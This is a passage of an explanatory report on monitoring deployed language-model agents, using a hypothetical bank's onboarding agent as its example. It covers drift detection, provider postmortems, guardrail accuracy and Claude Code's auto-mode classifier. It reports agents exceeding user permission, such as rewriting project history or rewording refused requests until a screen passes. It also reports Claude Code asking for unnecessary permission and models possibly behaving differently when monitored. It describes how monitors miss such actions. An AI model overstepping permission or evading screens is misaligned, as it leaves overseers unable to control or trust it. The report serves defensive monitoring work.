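A provider may train the model further and replace its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It may *quantise* the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. It may send some requests to a different model, or edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot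 Grok with an altered system prompt. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A fault in the provider's software can also damage the replies without anyone intending a change.

Most dashboards measure whether requests succeed and how long they take. A quantised model still returns fluent text without an error code, and may do so faster. Cesarano and Monperrus write that AI systems degrade silently instead of crashing. Response times can even improve when quality drops. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code, to shorten long delays, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A graph of response times would have shown an improvement while users complained that the tool had become less intelligent.

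### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

The simplest test is to keep 100 old cases with known answers, run them through the model every day and track the score. The test is easy to explain to a manager, and the bank can choose cases that matter to its work.

It is also fairly cheap if the questions are short. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sending 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sending them once a day would cost about $14 a year. Longer tests cost more. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, which ran a broad set of questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

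The main weakness is noise. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its daily score will usually fall between 84 and 96, so a three-point drop in its true average is too small to notice from one day to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with an ordinary significance test, the bank would need about 1,800 answers (18 days' worth) from before the change and as many from after it. The cumulative-sum test described earlier is a better way to combine the daily scores. But however much data the bank collects, it won't detect a change on tasks that the questions don't cover.

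A falling score can also be misread, as a dispute in 2023 showed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, and their results contributed to an argument over whether it was getting worse. Cesarano and Monperrus cite figures in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Critics replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability.

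A model's test score can change even when its ability doesn't. Suppose a model can't recognise primes and always answers "prime". It would score 100% on a list made up only of primes. If an update made it always answer "not prime", its score would fall to zero, although it was no worse at recognising primes. On a list with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, it would score 50% both before and after the update, so the score would not reveal that every answer had reversed.

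The bank could have a similar problem if the model started writing "I recommend refusal" where it used to write "Refuse". Software that expects the single word would count every such reply as an error. The bank could fix this by changing its software or its instructions, without looking for a new model. It could usually identify this kind of problem by reading some of the failed replies and rerunning those cases with different wording.

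The 2023 study is also weak evidence that providers change models silently. Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared explicitly different versions, although Cesarano and Monperrus describe a change that customers could neither reverse nor look up in a changelog.

### Comparing whole replies

The bank can also compare everything the model writes, without deciding which replies are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats replies as samples from a probability distribution and tests whether two sets came from the same one. For an open-weight model, testers can generate the reference set by running their own copy. The bank's model is proprietary, so the bank would have to use replies it saved at launch.

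The test takes about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten replies to each from the reference and ten from the live service. It then lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If $y$ and $y'$ are two reference replies, and $z$ and $z'$ are two live ones, the statistic is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)], \qquad k(y, z) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

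where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs and $k$ is the number of matching positions. This is a version of a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. If two old replies match at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15, then $D = 20 + 22 - 30 = 12$. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and $D$ would be close to zero.

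To decide whether 12 is large, the tester can pool the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate $D$ for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 12 or more, the tester concludes that the distribution changed.

In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that its text carries a hidden statistical mark). It was much worse at detecting mild compression, from 32-bit weights to 16-bit ones. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but had only a 75% chance of telling Meta's Llama-3.1 70B from the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, which a company might well substitute to save money.

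Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one of four Llama models as served by one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, even though a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version counted as a pass. Each audit cost at most 93 cents. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses this connection.

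The results are two years old, and a different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On coding problems, the size of the difference in distribution was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. But some deviations were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

An operator that can run an authentic copy of the model on its own machine can compare the service with that copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with queries that a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test. An operator that buys access through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own interface. *KBF* (2026) does this by using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. In trials on 16 endpoints,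 the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

### Tracking token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible one a probability, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. Even a one-word reply then includes several precise numbers, so the bank can detect a change with far less text.

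The method that Chauvin and colleagues proposed in 2025 sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It repeats this ten times, averages the log probability of each token, and compares the averages with earlier ones:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}} \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$. Averages are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. One reason they fluctuate is that the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests.

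The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. It had an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis model) of 0.915 at telling the altered models from the originals. The algebra questions scored 0.878 and Gao and colleagues' test only 0.670, so the simple method beat the more sophisticated one on these small changes. It also cost more than twice as much. The researchers designed this benchmark themselves to measure the small changes that their method is especially good at detecting.

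They also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody has confirmed them. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have been harmless. In one case the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service divided text into tokens.

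Most operators can't use this method on every model. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A provider can also make such tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from the output alone. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. If the model gives tokens A and B the internal scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

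$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting for deliberate randomness. When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose a small update raises A's score by 0.05. At $T = 1$, A now appears 51% of the time, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At $T = 0.01$, A appears 99% of the time, and a few samples are enough.

The researchers looked for such prompts by sending very short ones three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produced different first tokens. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five of these prompts three times a day. Because three samples can easily match by chance, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes, one of which matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an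 entirely different model.

A later search found at least one near-tied prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints, but it covered only cheap endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token.

The yearly costs below are the two papers' estimates for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

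| Test | What the operator needs | Yearly cost | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Known answers | $332 for 100 short questions | Small declines, and changes on other tasks |
| Whole replies | Saved replies or a reference copy | $146 | Mild compression and slight retraining |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | $0.14 | Changes that appear only after the first token |
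| Near-tied prompts | A visible first token | $2.20 | The same, and some changes too small to break the tie |

The last two tests use few enough resources to run all the time, but they detect changes without showing whether the model got worse. The bank could rerun its own labelled cases whenever one of these tests detects a change.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults:

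- From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic on 29 August made it worse, and two days later it reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
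- An update deployed on 25 and 26 August exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. It sometimes made the most probable token disappear from consideration.

Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. Its checks before release included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trials on small groups of users. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a degraded model could still reach the right answer. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on.

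Another obstacle was that Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so they couldn't easily examine the bad replies unless users had sent them as feedback. The symptoms also varied between platforms. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, so customers there had much less reason to complain. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's public notice about the faults.

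An operator's tests might not have done much better. When the software misrouted 0.8% of requests, none of a set of 100 daily questions would have reached a faulty server on 45% of days. With 15 near-tied prompts, that figure rises to 89%. Even when 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall score would have dropped by 1.6 points if the wrong servers scored ten points lower. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so the bank's test could have stayed on healthy servers while some of its applications went through faulty ones from start to finish.

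Researchers have started to work on detecting changes that affect only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, is meant to catch providers that quietly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It looks for replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, because substitution adds a few of these while leaving most replies unchanged. Legitimate differences in settings, such as temperature or a default system prompt, tend to shift all the replies a little. The company reports that the method works with a small number of queries. The same approach might help detect misrouting, but a faulty server running the right model could produce replies that stand out less.

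### Claude Code in 2026

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, argued in a GitHub post that Claude Code had become less effective since about February 2026. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she based this on her team's own records of more than 6,800 coding sessions, which contained nearly 235,000 tool calls. Her team counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

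These logs cover real work rather than a controlled test. The team's tasks may have become harder, and a count that starts at zero is hard to interpret unless the team was already running the same check.

In April, Anthropic confirmed that three changes had made Claude Code worse. The first, on 4 March, reduced the default reasoning. Anthropic had announced it inside the product, and its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter delays. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

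The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it on every later turn as well. Claude therefore continued to work while losing more and more of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April and removed four days later.

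Again, the company's checks had missed the faults. The memory bug got through automated tests and code reviews by both people and software. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, some of whom were using a different version of the product from the public's. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of these evaluations showed a 3% drop.

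Laurenzo thought the decline began around February, but the earliest change Anthropic lists is from March. She may have misjudged the start, or something else may also have changed. Users' trust had suffered by then. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

Anthropic says that none of this affected its programming interface, so the bank, which uses such an interface, would have had no problem. An AMD engineer who tested the interface every hour would have found nothing wrong either, because the faults were in Claude Code, the product built on top of it. To catch them, the engineer would have had to run test tasks through Claude Code and, for the memory bug, leave a session idle for an hour before continuing it. The word limit would have been easier to detect, because it would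 have appeared in ordinary logs as a sudden fall in the length of Claude's messages between tool calls.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also says that specific, reproducible examples from users enabled it to find the faults. The bank could supply such an example only if it had kept the full prompts and replies and its privacy rules allowed it to share them.

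## Screening inputs, outputs and actions automatically

The tests described so far look for changes across many cases, so they can't stop one wrongful refusal letter from going out. To do that, the bank has to check each application while the agent is working on it. Staff can't read 2,000 traces a day, so software has to do most of the checking.

### From text to verdict

A screening classifier is a model that labels an input, output or action as acceptable or not while the system runs. The bank's software sends it an item, such as an applicant's message, a tool call or a draft letter. The classifier returns a score, and the software compares the score with a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule as

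$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \sigma(f(x) + b) > \tau$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's raw output for item $x$, $b$ is a constant, $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software can block the item, tell the agent to try something else, hold the case for a person or just record the flag. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items and also flags more harmless ones.

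Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier learns this policy only indirectly, from the labelled examples. Developers can instead give a general language model, often called a judge, the written policy and the item to assess, and ask for a verdict. The bank can change a judge's policy by editing a paragraph, whereas it would have to retrain a classifier. But a judge costs more to run, and if it returns only a verdict, the bank has no threshold to adjust.

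What a screen is given to check can matter as much as which model it uses. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking retrieved documents and tool results as well as users' messages. For example, a sanctions service should return data, so a command in its reply strongly suggests tampering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that checking prompts and replies separately missed replies written in code words, which look harmless without the prompt. When one classifier read both together, professional attackers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

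Giving the screening system more information can also make it perform worse. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back reduced the classifier's performance in Anthropic's tests. But a classifier designed this way would miss the bank agent's mistake of confusing the applicant with a namesake, because it would not see the date of birth on the sanctions record.

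### Whose policy the screen applies

Operators can run several screening tools on their own machines. The best known is Llama Guard, a series of classifiers from Meta that label text as safe or unsafe under a list of categories such as violence. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, lists five Llama Guard models, the latest from 2025, and reports that none explains its verdicts or supports operator-defined categories. Some newer guardrail models do one or both.

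OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight judge. The bank could give it a policy such as "Flag any refusal where the applicant's date of birth differs from the one on the sanctions record", and it would return a verdict with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version fits on one H100, a high-end data-centre chip.

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets operators run checks of their choice on inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and replies. Any of these checks can use a separate classifier, such as Llama Guard, or the operator's own code.

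| Screen | Who sets the policy | Explains its verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | Meta, through its training examples | No |
| NemotronGuard (NVIDIA, 2025) | The developer, with room for the operator's categories | No |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | The developer, with room for the operator's categories | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | The operator, in writing | Yes |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | The operator, by choosing and writing checks | Depends on the check |
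| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic, with three sections that users can edit | Gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | Not to the operator |

The last row refers to classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own service. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written "constitution", mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A dishonest operator can't switch them off, which is an advantage of a policy fixed by the provider. But a polite letter refusing an honest applicant wouldn't violate a weapons policy or most lists of unsafe content, so the bank has to write its own policy to catch its own errors.

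### How often the screens are wrong

Tests in finance suggest that ready-made screens work poorly outside the categories their developers trained them on. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), staff at the financial data company Bloomberg tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. At least three people labelled most of the resulting 10,400 inputs. The researchers then ran four open guardrails on the inputs, first with the guardrail developers' categories and then with a prompt that added Bloomberg's.

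| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught: default | With Bloomberg's categories | Ordinary queries flagged: default | With Bloomberg's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

Describing the new categories in the prompt barely helped three of the guardrails. ShieldGemma improved, but only by flagging nearly a third of the 649 ordinary business queries. With their default categories, no guardrail caught more than 12% of the systems' unsafe replies. Some of what the guardrails missed broke Bloomberg's strict rules but wasn't obviously dangerous. For example, "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund, counted as unsafe because the answer could be financial advice.

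*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on artificial examples based on more than 150 real policies, with a harmless counterpart for each kind of violation. In finance, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of the unsafe examples and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 53%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none, probably because its categories cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm rather than fraud. Two of the authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells guardrails, but none of the 19 was its product.

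Newer versions of Llama Guard were not reliably better. Successive versions caught 14%, 83%, 49% (for the larger version of Llama Guard 3) and 61% of unsafe finance examples. Kang and colleagues' combined score for the version that caught 83% implies that only about 53% of its flags were correct. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, that means it flagged nearly three-quarters of the safe ones.

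Both studies tested models that learned a fixed list of categories, so the results may not apply to judges that read a policy. On OpenAI's own test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test was hard because an answer counted only if it was right under all of several policies at once. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the judge.

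None of these figures measures how well a screen would catch the bank's wrongful refusals. The bank would have to test the screen on errors from its own past decisions, and if the screen caught 95 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Collecting 100 serious errors by rechecking 100 random applications a day would take more than a year, so the bank would probably have to plant artificial errors in copies of old files. Capable models may also behave differently when monitored, which makes any such test less certain.

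### Rare errors and the number of alerts

Suppose the bank finds a screen that catches 95% of the applications in which the agent makes a serious error, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. There are four bad applications among the 2,000 each day, so the daily alerts are

$$4 \times 0.95 + 1{,}996 \times 0.02 = 3.8 + 39.9 \approx 44$$

Fewer than four of the 44 are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes over seven hours, or about one person's working day.

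The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) a}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are bad, $r$ is the share of bad cases the screen catches and $a$ is the false alarm rate. For half of the bank's alerts to be real, $a$ would have to fall from 2% to about 0.19%, which is close to the rate of bad applications itself. Gehrmann and colleagues give a more extreme example. If one query in 10,000 is malicious and the false alarm rate is 1%, a perfect screen blocks about 100 harmless queries for every malicious one.

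This is also why a filter can do well in a test but poorly in use. With default settings, Llama Guard 3 was right about 91% of the inputs it flagged in Bloomberg's test, but more than half of all the test inputs were unsafe. At the bank's rate of one bad case in 500, if the filter caught the same share of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary queries, only about 18% of its flags would be right. The 0.2% is itself uncertain because it represents a single query.

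The bank can move the threshold, but it has to accept either more reviewing or more missed errors. The rates below are invented to show the pattern.

| Bad applications caught | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Review time a day | Serious errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 204 | 34 hours | 15 |
| 95% | 2% | 44 | 7 hours | 73 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 13 | 2 hours | 292 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 4 | 45 minutes | 584 |

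A screen can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. The 44 files flagged each day contain 3.8 serious errors on average, while 44 files picked at random each day would contain about one every 11 days. It is harder to keep reviewers alert when 40 of the 44 files are fine. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. They also note that whoever reviews a flagged onboarding decision must judge whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Ten minutes may therefore be too low an estimate for the hardest files.

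Before anyone relies on the alerts, the bank can run the screen silently for a month and count them. Cunningham and colleagues measured their system this way on a month of real traffic. A silent run measures how much review work the screen will create, but not how many errors it missed.

### Two-stage screening

Running a capable judge on every step could cost nearly as much as running the agent. Two-stage screening reduces the cost by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per item and $q$ is the share of items that go to the second stage, the average cost per item is

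$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Because the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

Anthropic's experience illustrates the formula. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the company's first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A classifier that read prompts and replies together cost 50% more than that system. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier's cost is 1, the average cost became $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so making the second stage cheaper would have saved little.

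So they replaced the first stage with a *probe*, a small formula applied to numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its reply. A probe needs almost no extra computation. This one sent on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of its previous level. The paper gives the final system's added computation as 3.5% of the earlier generation's. The earlier figure was 23.7%, so the new one is about 0.8%, consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

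The fall in refusals is less clear than the fall in cost. Anthropic says refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study's 5,000 conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the earlier generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement was much smaller. Two intermediate versions also refused slightly less than the final one.

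The evidence for better security is also encouraging but limited. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier one. If the new system were no more secure, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Google DeepMind's version uses the probe's result when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that referring 8% of cases this way produced fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. They studied only requests for help with cyberattacks, and say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the screen.

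The bank can't use a probe on a model that it reaches through a provider's interface, because the interface doesn't return the model's internal numbers. It could use one on an open-weight model, or use a small classifier as the first stage. If the bank sent the 44 daily alerts to a judge that confirmed 95% of the real ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, staff would receive about eight alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and could review them in an hour and a quarter. But the combined screen would catch 90% of serious errors instead of 95%, so the number missed would rise from 73 a year to about 142. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, for instance by reading 03/04 as 4 March.

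### Screening an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode screens actions in two stages. Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without screening. A fast filter checks all other actions and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it. By August 2026, auto mode was the starting mode on three of Anthropic's plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

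| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

These are Anthropic's own figures. The 52 dangerous actions are from real sessions in which Claude went further than the Anthropic employee using it wanted. Because the sample is so small, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells Claude to "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

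An outside test produced much worse results, though the available account is second-hand. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Part of the gap comes from actions that auto mode lets through without calling the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check. Another Claude model did the labelling, with human checks, so some labels may be wrong.

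Tests of this kind need harmless-looking actions that the task doesn't require. *Ajar* (2026) generates them from ordinary tasks. In one banking task, the agent has to read "landlord-notices.txt", and the tests check whether the screen would also let it read "address-change.txt", look up the account balance or send money to a stranger. Ajar's results for five agent defences show that neither success at ordinary tasks nor resistance to known attacks reveals how much unnecessary access a defence allows. For the bank, the equivalent would be an agent fetching a credit history that nobody asked for.

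Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long task. If the bank screened all 25 steps with auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate, about 9.5% of applications ($1 - 0.996^{25}$), or 190 a day, would have at least one harmless step blocked. Auto mode keeps this manageable by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. It calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The bank could do the same for a blocked lookup, but an agent that keeps rewording a refused request until it passes could hide the error the bank wants to find.

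### Where to concentrate the effort

The nonprofit Partnership on AI uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and stops the agent or calls in a person. Its September 2025 paper, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, names three conditions that make this monitoring more necessary.

| Condition | Greater need | Lesser need | The bank's agent |
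|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure would be | Handling sensitive financial data, or work in a regulated high-risk field | Scheduling, or summarising text | High |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Paying money, deleting data or sending messages | Working in a test environment | Low once the letter goes out |
| Affordances: what the agent's design allows it to do | Choosing and combining tools freely, or remembering past sessions | Using fixed tools and workflows | Limited, if the 25 steps are fixed |

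The framework reflects the judgement of contributors from companies, universities and civil society. Its conditions don't give operators a formula for weighing high stakes against limited affordances, for instance. According to the framework, monitoring can cost as much as the agent itself and, if poorly calibrated, can overwhelm the people who receive the alerts.

The conditions are useful for choosing between steps in a task as well as between agents. The bank doesn't need an instant verdict on the sanctions lookup at step 14, because nothing irreversible has happened yet. It needs a verdict before it sends the letter or opens the account. If it delays both actions until screening finishes, it can use a slower and better judge, but applicants wait a few minutes longer.

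Srikumar, who also worked on the framework, and Nguyen argue that companies currently decide what to monitor according to engineering budgets, when they should decide according to risk. Limits on review time support their argument. A bank with seven hours of review time a day could use all of it on false alarms from a tool that summarises meetings, leaving none for the agent that refuses customers.

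It is hard to know which agents are low-risk. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email. An operator that ranked the assistant by its everyday work might have put it in the lowest tier. It would be safer to rank agents by what they can read and do, and to review a small random sample from the lowest tier in case the ranking is wrong.

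## Rules, human approval and shutdown

A screening classifier estimates whether an action is acceptable, so it will sometimes be wrong. Some of the bank's requirements are exact enough for ordinary code to check instead. Suppose the bank gives its agent a tool that opens accounts. Software can enforce the rule "no account is opened before the identity check has succeeded" on every application, but other decisions still need a person.

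### Checking a rule against events

Runtime verification compares a written property with the events so far and gives one of the three verdicts described earlier. If $u$ is the history and $\varphi$ is the property, then

$$\text{verdict}(u, \varphi) = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if every possible continuation of } u \text{ meets } \varphi \\ \text{violated} & \text{if no possible continuation does} \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

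For one application, the bank's rule might produce these verdicts:

| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the application | Undecided |
| The identity check returns "unreadable scan" | Undecided |
| The identity check returns "passed" | Satisfied |
| The agent opens the account | Satisfied |

If the agent had opened the account straight after the unreadable scan, the verdict would have been "violated" from then on, because a later check can't change the order of events. If the applicant had given up after the scan instead, the verdict would have stayed undecided, and the bank would have had nothing to correct. The bank needs a separate monitor for each application, because with a single monitor for the whole agent, the first successful check would satisfy the rule for every later applicant.

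A monitor that reads only completed events would report a violation after the account was open. Cruz (2026) points out in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that logging a failure doesn't repair a task that can no longer recover. To prevent the violation, the software has to check the history together with the proposed action, and block the action if the verdict would be "violated".

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to use a tool. The condition consists of one or more yes-or-no tests, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The response can stop the task, ask a person, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. The bank's rule would look like this:

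```
rule @identity_check_first
trigger
  OpenAccount
check
  !identity_check_succeeded
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition describes the forbidden case. The bank's engineers would have to write the test `identity_check_succeeded` themselves, as code that searches the trace for a "passed" result with the same application number. If they checked only for a completed call to the identity-checking tool, the unreadable scan would count as a success. They might also replace `stop` with a response that runs the missing check, so the application can continue.

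AgentSpec intercepts the agent's main loop in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, so it can't intercept an action that reaches the bank's systems another way. If the agent could write directly to the customer database, it could create an account without triggering the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Test | Without rules | With rules |
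|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | Tried to run code 422 times | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 |
| Household robot | Hazardous tasks in 10 categories | Completed 0% to 79%, depending on the category | Completed none |
| Household robot | Safe tasks | Completed 59% | Completed 54% |
| Self-driving software | 8 scenarios based on past driving failures | Broke a traffic law, crashed or got stuck | Passed every run |

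The 333 flagged programs are 79% of the total, although the paper claims to have stopped over 90% of unsafe code. The higher figure is right only if one leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code that didn't contain the bug it had been told to write. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining 364 programs. Most of the misses among these were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only three of 25 programs. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged about 17% of them harmless.

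The rules added very little delay. Testing their conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical coding task. At 3 milliseconds each, checking all 25 of the bank's steps would take less than a tenth of a second. Asking a person or another model takes much longer.

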